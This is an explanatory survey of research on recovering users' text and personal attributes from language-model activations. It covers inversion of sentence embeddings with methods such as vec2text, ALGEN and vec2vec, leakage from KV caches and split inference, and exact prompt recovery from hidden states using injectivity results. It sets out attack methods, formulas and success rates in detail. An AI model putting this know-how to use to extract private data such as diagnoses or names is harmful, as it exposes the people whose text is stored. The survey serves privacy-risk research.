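# Recovering user data from the internal activations of language models

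## What activations are, where they are kept and who could read them

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is text, and even a short message produces hundreds of thousands of activations. Most disappear within a fraction of a second, but companies keep some to save computing time, send some from one machine to another, show some to safety auditors, or store some so that a search system can find similar documents.

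Researchers have built methods that turn activations back into the text, sometimes word for word, and other methods that extract facts about the writer. Before that, many engineers had for years treated activations as a safe stand-in for the text, because a row of several thousand decimals doesn't look like writing. How well these methods work depends heavily on which activations someone holds and what else they have to work with.

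### One prompt on its way through a model

A language model's tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "Anna has lupus and takes", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A real tokenizer might split "lupus" in two, but in this example each word is one token, so the prompt has five. For every token in the vocabulary, the model has a row of learned numbers called the token's input embedding. Looking up the five rows gives five vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and the rest of the computation involves only vectors.

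The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the query for "takes" with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and uses the result to decide how much of each token's value to mix in. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. Out come five new vectors, one per position, and these are the layer's hidden states. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, write the step as

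h_j = FFN_j(MHA_j(h_{j−1}))

where MHA is the attention part, FFN the feed-forward part, and h_j a table with one row per token and one column per dimension of the model.

The tables are large even for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists the model as having a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. Five tokens therefore give 20,480 numbers after each layer and about 655,000 across all the layers.

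After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden states by one more learned matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For this prompt, a drug name might have the highest probability. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the next step.

In this design, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "lupus" depends on "Anna has lupus" and nothing later, while the state at the last position depends on the entire prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this last state almost always differs from the state any other prompt would give. Because attention only runs backwards, new tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can store these in the KV cache instead of recomputing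 them at every step.

Sentence embeddings come from similar models but are used for a different purpose. A search system needs one vector of fixed size per text, whatever the text's length, with texts of similar meaning close together. An embedding model therefore computes a vector for each token and then pools them. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, give the two common ways of pooling a text of ℓ tokens: take the last vector, Φ(x) = h_ℓ, or take the average, Φ(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ h_i. Hidden states keep one row per token, and the model uses them for the next step of its computation rather than for search. Dong and colleagues give this difference as one reason inversion methods built for embeddings work poorly on hidden states.

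### Where activations leave the computation

The oldest and most familiar place where activations are kept is the vector database. A company that wants its chatbot to look things up in internal documents computes a sentence embedding for each passage and often stores the embeddings with a hosting service. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the owner as sending the host only embeddings and never the text, which was part of the arrangement's appeal.

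Split inference sends hidden states over a network. A phone that cannot run a whole large model runs the first few layers and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. Machines also send each other hidden states when they share a model too big for any one of them. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) calls this setup collaborative inference. In the version Fan and Wang study, the server receives no information about the user's prompt except the hidden states at the split.

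Caches are less visible to users and much more common. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so providers keep the KV cache for that shared beginning and reuse it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, "the prompt cache stores key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves" (a tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions). OpenAI may keep these tensors, encrypted, in storage attached to the graphics processors for up to 24 hours, and customers cannot clear them manually. Microsoft's Azure service has the same 24-hour maximum for extended caching and offers no way to opt out of caching altogether, according to its *prompt caching* guide. Under prompt caching, Anthropic does not store prompts but holds KV cache representations in memory until the cache expires, according to its *API and data retention* page.

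Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block that every token updates. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, point out that a KV entry belongs to one token while an entry in the recurrent state combines information from many tokens, so nobody can remove a single fact from the state by deleting one entry.

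Safety monitoring is another reason to read activations. Hidden states are good indicators of invented facts and of attempts to get around a model's rules, so a provider can run a probe (a small classifier) on them while the model answers, or use a verbalizer (a language model that describes them in words). Neither method requires storing the activations, but a provider that wants to check or retrain its detector has a reason to log them. An outside auditor may also need to see them. Dong and colleagues treat that auditor as a possible attacker who follows all the rules of the audit but secretly keeps the hidden states to analyze later.

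Researchers share activations too. Alignment-Lab-AI's *hstatest*, a public dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, consists of about 12 GB of files with "hidden_states" in their names. Thieves can also steal activations from any of these stores.

### What decides how much someone can recover

Recovery depends heavily on which activations a person can observe. Hidden states at every position are the richest case, because they allow the text to be recovered one token at a time, using each recovered token to find the next. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) contrasts this with a pooled vector, which has to be inverted all at once. The hidden state at the last position alone is an intermediate case. Nikolaou and colleagues hold that it is enough in principle, but their recovery algorithm needs the states at all positions, and they leave recovery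 from the last position alone to future work.

Knowing the model's weights matters nearly as much. Someone who has them can run a guess through the same layers and compare the resulting activations with the ones they already have. They can also calculate which small change to the guess would bring the two closer, which works better than trying sentences at random. Fan and Wang's simulated server, which had the weights, recovered at least 92% of the prompt's tokens on average for every model they tested.

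An observer without the weights may still be able to query the model by submitting text and seeing the activations that come back. The observer can use queries to check guesses and to train a decoder, a second model that learns to turn activations into text. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each cost only $35 at 2023 prices. Blocking queries offers little protection. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) reports an attack that made no queries to the target model and still recovered 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from the embeddings of clinical notes.

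The last condition is what text the observer has that resembles the victim's. A decoder trained on programming questions will do worse on medical ones. Dong and colleagues assume that whoever trains a decoder has text roughly like the victim's, but their methods for known weights work without any information about the subject. Having either the weights or similar text therefore partly makes up for lacking the other.

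The combinations that come up in practice look roughly like this:

| Who holds the activations | What they observe | Weights known? | Can query? | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a vector database (Morris and colleagues) | One pooled vector per text | Not necessarily | Yes, if the embedding model is open to the public | Public text, often close enough |
| Server in split inference (Fan and Wang) | Every position, after one layer | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
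| Outside auditor (Dong and colleagues) | Every position, at chosen layers | Often not | Yes | The auditor's own, roughly similar |
| Provider with a KV cache | Keys and values for every cached position | Yes | Yes | Usually plenty |

### Three things an observer may want

Song and Raghunathan sorted attacks on embeddings by their goal in 2020, and the division has lasted even though their results now look modest.

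The most obvious goal is to reconstruct the text itself, exactly or approximately, which is called inversion. Song and Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words, but not their order, from popular sentence embeddings.

Someone may instead want a fact about the user, such as age or occupation, rather than the wording. This is called attribute inference. Song and Raghunathan used it to identify authors. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they could pick the writer of a new sentence out of hundreds of candidates far more often than earlier methods of style analysis could. Recovering the text reveals every attribute it mentions, but attribute inference can also work for attributes the text never mentions. Fu and colleagues predicted personal attributes of people whose writing their classifier had not seen, using only a small, noisy part of the recurrent state.

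Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given text or person is in a dataset. Song and Raghunathan tried it on the training data of an embedding model, and their attack did about 30% better than random guessing. It can also be attempted on any collection of stored vectors. If the collection comes from a cancer clinic, confirming that a person is in it already discloses private information about them.

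### Measuring a reconstruction

Suppose the original text is "Anna Lindqvist learned on Monday that she has lupus", and an attacker's method returns "Anna Lindqvist has lupus, doctors said Monday".

Exact match is the share of texts recovered without any error, so this one counts as a failure, just as gibberish would.

Token F1 measures overlap. Counting words as tokens, the reconstruction has seven, and five of them occur in the original, a precision of 5/7. The original has nine tokens, of which the reconstruction contains five, a recall of 5/9. F1 combines the two:

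F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.625, or 62.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Word order makes no difference to it.

Semantic similarity instead measures how close the two sentences are in meaning. The researcher runs both through an embedding model, which turns each into a vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way. Both sentences are about a woman named Anna Lindqvist who has lupus, so the score should be high.

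If the method had returned "Anna Lindqvist learned on Monday that she has tonsillitis", eight of the nine words would be right and F1 would rise to 89, but the diagnosis would stay private. The reconstruction with the lower score is the harmful one, but none of the three measures reflects this because they don't distinguish an illness from a filler word.

Exact match is the easiest measure to misread because it falls quickly as prompts get longer. Dong and colleagues inverted a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3 with a token F1 of 86.88, which is accurate enough to compromise the patient's privacy. Yet their exact-match rate on long prompts was zero, since a single wrong token makes a match fail. Comparing rates between studies is also risky. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to different data with different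 settings, and states that its rates are not a like-for-like check on theirs.

The clearest evidence on names comes from Morris and colleagues' test on hospital notes. They took notes in which fake names replaced the real ones, cut each to 32 tokens, computed sentence embeddings and tried to reconstruct the text from them. The method recovered the full name in 89% of the notes, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Some errors were small, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson", and a colleague or neighbour would probably still recognise her from that.

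Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) argue in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* that exact recovery is the wrong standard, since an attacker who breaks into a database mostly wants to learn something confidential from it. They inverted embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron and used GPT-4 to check whether each garbled result leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 labeled more than 80% of the results as leaks for every embedding model they tried. This test is lenient, since "any information" could mean just the topic. Still, one ungrammatical reconstruction kept the place name St. Lucie, the printing and the picture that was making money, which is most of the email's content.

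Similarity scores can mislead in the opposite direction, because recovered text can score high and still lack the details that identify someone. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia passages, a simple decoder with no rounds of correction reached an average cosine similarity of 0.91 but recovered no passage exactly. On the hospital notes, the same kind of decoder scored 0.78 and recovered the full name in only 11% of them.

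The method also seems to affect which words are recovered incorrectly. Słowikowski and Majewski searched for each token using known weights, and most of their errors fell on very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma. The input embeddings of these tokens are so close together that a tiny error picks the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the search recovered them more reliably. If this held generally, exact match would always understate the danger. But Słowikowski and Majewski tested only GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, on ten-token prompts, and Morris and colleagues found something closer to the reverse with sentence embeddings. Their decoder did best on generic medical words like "arrived" and worst on specific ones like "hypoxic".

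## Recovering text from sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding reduces a whole text to a single vector, often of 768 or 1,536 numbers, which should make the text hard to recover. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan could recover only unordered words. By the end of 2023, researchers could recover whole sentences with the words in the right order, and much of the work since then has aimed to do this with less information.

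The obvious way to recover text from an embedding is to train a language model to write out the text when given the vector. Li, Xu and Song built such a decoder in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) and called the attack GEIA, for generative embedding inversion attack. The attacker collects ordinary texts, sends each one to the encoder (the model that computes the embeddings) and stores it with the vector the encoder returns. During training, the decoder receives the vector where the first token of a prompt would normally go, and learns to produce the matching text token by token. According to *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), the attack assumes only that the attacker has some auxiliary texts to send to the encoder.

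In one of Li and colleagues' examples, all five reconstructions contained the phrase "love plants", and three also contained "hiking" and "environmental activist". Older methods returned mostly punctuation and words like "the" for the same sentence. GEIA often recovers the gist, but it generates text in one pass, with no step that would reveal a mistake such as "asthma" in place of "lupus".

### Guess, check and correct

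Morris and colleagues added a check, and called the result vec2text. An attacker who can query the encoder can embed any guess and measure how close it comes to the stolen vector. Recovering the text then becomes a search for

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen vector, φ is the encoder and x can be any text at all. If the cosine is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original, because different texts hardly ever share an embedding. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text uses two trained models to narrow the search. The inverter, which works much like GEIA's decoder, turns e into a first guess. The corrector then edits that guess again and again.

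For each edit, the corrector receives the stolen vector e, the vector ê of the current guess, the difference e − ê, and the tokens of the guess. A small network expands each of the three vectors into 16 vectors the size of token embeddings, so that an ordinary text model can take them as input. Morris and colleagues ran the inverter on texts they already had and trained the corrector to produce the true text from the inverter's faulty version, so it learned which changes in wording correspond to which differences between vectors.

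Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, and the encoder turned "Anna has lupus" into e = (0.60, 0.80). The attacker has only e. The inverter guesses "Anna has asthma", which the encoder maps to ê = (0.96, 0.28). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.80. The difference e − ê is (−0.36, 0.52). Suppose that in training, differences in roughly this direction occurred when the guess named a lung disease and the true text named an autoimmune one. The corrector therefore proposes "Anna has rheumatoid arthritis", with "Anna had asthma" as an alternative. The arthritis sentence encodes to (0.80, 0.60), which has a cosine of 0.96 with e. The alternative encodes to (0.936, 0.352), which has a cosine of 0.84. The attacker keeps the arthritis sentence and starts the next round with a much smaller difference, (−0.20, 0.20). If the corrector now proposes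 "Anna has lupus", the cosine reaches 1 and the search ends.

In one run, Morris and colleagues embedded a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954, and recovered the text in four guesses. The first guess had 11 August 1974 and Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original embedding. The second had the right year but gave 18 August and "Egeland", and its similarity was 0.99. The third was missing only a comma, which the fourth added.

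Most of the method's success comes from giving the corrector the embedding of its own guess. After 50 rounds on 32-token Wikipedia passages, the corrector had recovered 52.0% exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that never received this embedding. The quality of the first guess matters much less. Vec2text recovered 50.0% of passages in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round, helps much more than a better first guess.

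### The original results and a second look at them

Morris and colleagues trained one pair of models to invert GTR-base, an open encoder, using 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. They trained others on web passages from the MS MARCO collection to invert text-embedding-ada-002, then one of OpenAI's main commercial encoders. On Wikipedia, fifty rounds of correction with beam search raised the token F1 from 67, for the inverter's first guesses, to 99, and raised exact matches from 0 to 92%. A GEIA-style decoder scored a token F1 of 47 in the same comparison.

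Such a large jump seemed suspicious, and *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released.

| Encoder and texts | Average length | Exact match, 2023 | Exact match, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| text-embedding-ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% |
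| text-embedding-ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The results in the middle row collapsed because Seputis and colleagues had to use a model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues had used one trained on texts of up to 32 tokens for that test but never released it. When Seputis and colleagues varied the length of the texts, each of the two models they tested did best at the length of its training texts, and the 128-token model did poorly on short ones, though they could not say exactly why. An attacker who doesn't know how long the hidden texts are may therefore need several inversion models.

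Longer texts are also harder to recover exactly. When length rose from 32 to 81 tokens, exact matches for the OpenAI encoder fell from 60.9% to 8.0%, while token F1 fell only from 96 to 84. The vector has a fixed size, so a longer text presumably leaves less room for each word.

The 2023 paper's least reliable results are those on unfamiliar kinds of text. Morris and colleagues reported a token F1 of 98.6 for questions from Quora, which average about 16 tokens, and Seputis and colleagues got 98.5. But Seputis and colleagues got only 42.7 for biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, compared with the original 59.5, and 36.4 for news articles, compared with 51.5. From the experiment logs, they concluded that the original team had tested some collections on as few as 90 texts and may have used better-trained models than the ones it released. Vec2text therefore carries over to new subjects, but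 less well than the 2023 paper suggested, at least with the public models.

They also tested the models on real passwords from a 2015 leak, which have almost no meaning to embed. Without any training on passwords, the model for OpenAI's encoder exactly recovered 36% of the easy ones (ones like "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none. Still, the OpenAI result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an embedding keeps a text's meaning and drops its spelling.

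### Newer commercial encoders

OpenAI has since released newer encoders, and other companies sell their own. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Kareem Elaasar and Cristina Lopes trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and included GTR-base for comparison. They took 800 texts from each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long to limit the effect of length on the results. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

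| Exact matches | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These figures are well below 92%, but the attack was also much weaker. It used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search, whereas Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds with beam search. An attacker who used more rounds and beam search would probably recover more. Training both models for text-embedding-3-small took only about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

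The 47.4% figure for health texts comes from requests to a chatbot that contained a word such as "symptom" or "vaccine", none of them from patient records. Many such requests begin in the same few ways ("What are the symptoms of..."), which makes them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the decoder without a vector, or with the wrong one, so their results don't show how much of the 47.4% came from the embedding and how much from the decoder's familiarity with common questions. Still, people do ask chatbots questions like these, and predictable wording helps a real attacker too.

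In the paraphrase test, Elaasar and Lopes had a language model reword each general instruction while keeping its meaning, then tried to recover the reworded version. Exact matches fell for all three encoders, for example from 24.5% to 19.8% with text-embedding-3-small. One plausible reason is that an encoder puts different phrasings of the same request close together, and the decoder outputs the most common one. This gives little protection, as an example in the paper shows. The original asked about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, and the reconstruction asked about its symptoms and treatment, which still reveals the disease even though the match isn't exact.

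### Getting by with fewer pairs

Vec2text usually needs millions of text-vector pairs from the target encoder. An attacker can easily collect these if the encoder is open to the public, but a company may run a private one or limit how many queries each customer can make. The attacker might then have only a few texts that leaked along with their vectors.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, split the problem in two. First the attacker trains a decoder for an encoder of their own, using 150,000 public texts, which took Chen and colleagues about three hours on a single graphics card. This step has nothing to do with the victim. The attacker then needs a way to convert the victim's vectors into the kind their own decoder accepts, and a single matrix turns out to do this quite well. With the victim's vectors for the leaked texts as the rows of E_V, and the attacker's own vectors for the same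 texts as the rows of E_A, the best matrix in the least-squares sense is

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the inverse in this formula does not exist, and the attacker uses a generalised version, the Moore-Penrose inverse, instead. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and gives the result to the decoder. The alignment involves no further training.

Chen and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 100 with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With one leaked pair, the score was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. It rose above 20 with 30 pairs and to between 38 and 46 with 1,000 pairs, depending on the encoder. Vec2text stayed below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. The decoder seems to be the main limit, since it scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, which needed no conversion.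 When the hidden texts came from a different source than the decoder's training data, scores dropped to between 15 and 22.

Like ALGEN, the query-free attack in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* relies on leaked text-embedding pairs, which it uses to train an imitation of the real encoder. Chen and colleagues put the number of pairs at about 8,000.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, went the other way, giving up leaked pairs in exchange for live queries. Their method builds the text one token at a time. Suppose it has reached "Anna has". A small language model proposes a varied set of next tokens, such as "lupus", "asthma" and "been". The attacker's own encoder embeds each of the longer sentences, and a matrix W converts those vectors into the victim's format. Only the most promising candidates go to the real encoder. The vectors that come back improve the conversion:

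W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

Here E contains the attacker's vectors for every candidate queried so far, Ẽ contains the real encoder's vectors for the same candidates, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps W from overfitting when there are few examples. The formula closely resembles ALGEN's, but the attacker makes the pairs of vectors during the attack, so the paired texts become more like the hidden text as the guess improves. Each candidate's score combines how natural it is as a continuation with how close its vector is to the stolen one. Closeness counts more as W becomes more accurate.

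On medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text reached a Rouge-L of 25.6, against 14.2 for ALGEN and 8.5 for vec2text. The comparison puts vec2text at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues gave it only 1,000 pairs from unrelated web text and it was designed for millions. A score of 25.6 means that Zero2Text recovered scattered words and phrases rather than sentences. Its main advantage is that its results hardly changed between web passages and medical abstracts, because it has no training data that could differ from the target text.

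*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) tries to avoid querying the embedding model repeatedly. Its masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and uses the vector to fill them in over several passes, without re-embedding each guess.

### Translating between encoders

A thief who copies a vector database may not have any of the original texts or access to the encoder, and may not know which encoder produced the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that a large collection of vectors can be enough by itself to recover information about the texts.

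The idea behind their method, vec2vec, is that good encoders agree about which texts resemble each other, even when their vectors look nothing alike. Two notes about lupus will be close together under any of them, and both will be far from a lunch order. The attacker takes the stolen vectors and a second collection from a known encoder, computed from entirely different texts, and trains a translator between them. An input adapter A₁ maps a stolen vector into a shared space, a common network T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ produces a vector in the known encoder's format:

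F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A matching function F₂ translates the other way. There are no known correct translations to train on, so training relies on conditions that any good translation would satisfy. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to produce vectors that the second network classifies as genuine. A vector translated by F₁ and then by F₂ should end up close to where it started, F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x. Any two vectors should also be about as similar after translation as before. When Jha and colleagues removed just one of these conditions, the translator stopped working.

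One test of a method for translating vectors between encoders checked whether each translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of about 8,000 others. For one pair of encoders, this happened 91% of the time after training on a million vectors from each. The rate was still 81% with 50,000 stolen vectors, but fell to 1% with 10,000. A large company's database would therefore be big enough, but a small clinic's might not be. After training on Wikipedia text, the method was less reliable on medical records than on tweets. Between encoders built on different base models, it matched 1% to 60% of the records, depending on the pair, compared with 53% to 100% of the tweets.

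Once the vectors are in a known format, the attacker can run an ordinary inversion method on them. Jha and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' method to 50 Enron emails. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. The reconstructions were rough, keeping the topic and sometimes a name but not the exact wording. For example, an email asking for approval of an expense report came back as something about an "upcoming expense statement", and one to a man called John about trades came back as future transactions that "may await John G".

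### Finding out which encoder it is

Nearly all the other methods work better, or only work, if the attacker knows the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, July 2026) showed that a search system's results can reveal which encoder it uses. The attacker, who never sees a vector, submits a question, notes which documents come back, and runs the same question through each candidate encoder on their own copy of the documents. The attacker then rules out any candidate that retrieves a different set.

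With 13 candidate encoders and three documents returned per search, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions could each tell all the candidates apart. With five documents per search, 4,547 could. Meaningless strings of letters also worked, because the system has to retrieve something even when no document is relevant. Refusing to return documents below a similarity of 0.6 cut the number of useful questions to 194, but it also ruined ordinary searches for at least one encoder. The attack works only if the documents are public and the true encoder is on the attacker's list. Company files usually aren't public, but a public medical or legal search tool may meet both requirements, and in that case the private data is the users' questions.

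Raelijohn and colleagues also compared what earlier attacks demand. They list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but Chen and colleagues compute its matrix from vectors together with their texts. They also state that every attack requires either access to the encoder or leaked pairs, which leaves out vec2vec. With those two points corrected, the requirements look like this:

| Method | Text-vector pairs needed beforehand | Queries to the real encoder during the attack |
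|---|---|---|
| GEIA | About 100,000 | None |
| Vec2text | Usually millions | Every round of correction |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000 | None |
| Zero2Text | None | Throughout |
| Vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of vectors | None |

Attacks that require less generally recover text less accurately. Only vec2text has reliably recovered whole sentences word for word, so keeping an encoder and its texts private still offers some protection, though it no longer makes the vectors safe.

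### What is still difficult

Long passages are still the clearest limit on recovery. Many encoders accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues did not go beyond 128. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed abstracts of clinical trials, which average 304 tokens, by connecting the embedding to Llama-3.1-8B through a small adapter and training the combination on about 190,000 abstracts. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the originals, against 0.77 for a vec2text model further trained on the same abstracts. That is close enough to convey what a trial was about, but it is weak evidence that the number of patients or the dose is right, because a sentence with the wrong birthday and town can score 0.99.

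Numbers are generally harder to recover than names. Chen and colleagues measured how well ALGEN recovered different kinds of detail from 1,000 pairs. On a scale of 0 to 100, product names scored around 50, organisations around 30, dates 11 to 15, and plain numbers 7 to 29. Training an encoder for search does little to make it separate 18 August from 25 August, since hardly any search depends on the difference. Vec2text can often find the right date anyway, because it keeps checking its guess against the embedding until no difference remains, but this requires access to the encoder.

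The evidence on rare names is mixed. Morris and colleagues found that vec2text did better on words that were common in its training data, but it also recovered some words that had never appeared there, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens. It did well at recovering full names from hospital notes, but the texts were very short and each contained a name, which is close to the best case for an attacker. Elaasar and Lopes did not score names or numbers separately, so their test doesn't show how often someone with a stolen vector from a current commercial encoder could recover a patient's surname or drug dose.

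## Exact recovery of a prompt when the model's weights are known

Someone who has a model's weights and the hidden states at every position of a prompt can nearly always recover the prompt word for word, without training a decoder first. Two groups have published ways to do this. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, were testing the privacy of services that run language models on other people's computers. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) started from the mathematical question of whether two different prompts can ever produce the same hidden state.

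### Why different prompts almost never share a hidden state

Some parts of a transformer do throw information away. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) as for (11, 12, 13). One might expect a long stack of such steps to merge some prompts completely. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a decoder-only transformer this almost never happens:

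s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ is the set of all the model's weights, and r is the final layer's hidden state at the last position. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Under the theorem, a model with random starting weights is injective with probability one for all prompts that fit in its context window, and stays injective through any finite number of training steps.

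The proof keeps the prompts fixed and varies the weights. Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ and turns one prompt into the number θ² and another into θ. The two prompts produce the same number only if θ² = θ, which means θ = 0 or θ = 1. A θ drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling 0 or 1.

A real model has billions of weights, but the argument is similar. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a function of the weights:

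h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every operation in the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. The difference between two prompts' last states is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve on a plane. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, the construction switches off everything except the input embeddings and position signals, so the last state shows which token is there. If the prompts differ only earlier, it sets one attention head to attend almost only to the first mismatch and copy that token's value to the end. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, and a finite union of sets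 without volume has no volume, so the set of weights that give any two prompts the same last state has measure zero.

Training could undo this if it moved many different starting weights onto the same collision. Suppose the toy model's loss is (θ − 1)²/2. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ to θ − η(θ − 1). With η = 1, every starting weight lands exactly on 1, where the two prompts collide. With η = 1/2, each step covers half the remaining distance, so θ never reaches 1 unless it started there. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a transformer, with step sizes between 0 and 1, behaves like the second case. A step can stretch or squeeze a region of possible weights, but it can't reduce the region's volume to zero.

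The theorem's proof assumes numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. In the toy model, after 60 half-steps from θ = 0.5, the remaining distance to 1 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers would store the weight as exactly 1, and the prompts would collide. All the weights a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover any model that anyone has run.

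*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but lists other common practices that the extended result does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision training. The proof also excludes ReLU, an older activation function with a sharp corner, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic functions instead. A developer could still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. For ordinary models, the theorem is a good reason to expect no collisions, but researchers still need to test for them.

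### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, The Pile (a large mixed text collection), and Python code. They compared the last-position states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, defined as distances below 10⁻⁶, in any layer of any model. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times that threshold, and distances usually grew in later layers. The closest pairs they inspected were almost the same text, such as two copies of a configuration file that differed only in blank lines at the end.

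They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results in pairs. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3-1B, and report comparing more than 343 billion pairs for each model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, which would give roughly 13 billion pairs across all ten prompts.

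In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each and ended every one with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever came before, so a model could in principle discard the passage by then. All three models they tested still produced a different final-layer state for each passage. The smallest distance between any two states was 3.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini. A hidden state can therefore carry traces of a user's earlier text even when that text doesn't affect the next word.

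These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion prompts of just two tokens. But von Strauss also found no collisions when testing a different pool of 100,000 texts on Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

Rounding is the most likely cause of collisions in practice. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in quantized models either, and they write that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance between states. Their own figures only partly support this:

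| Smallest distance, final layer | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Full precision, same comparison | Full precision, main search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 | 0.620 |
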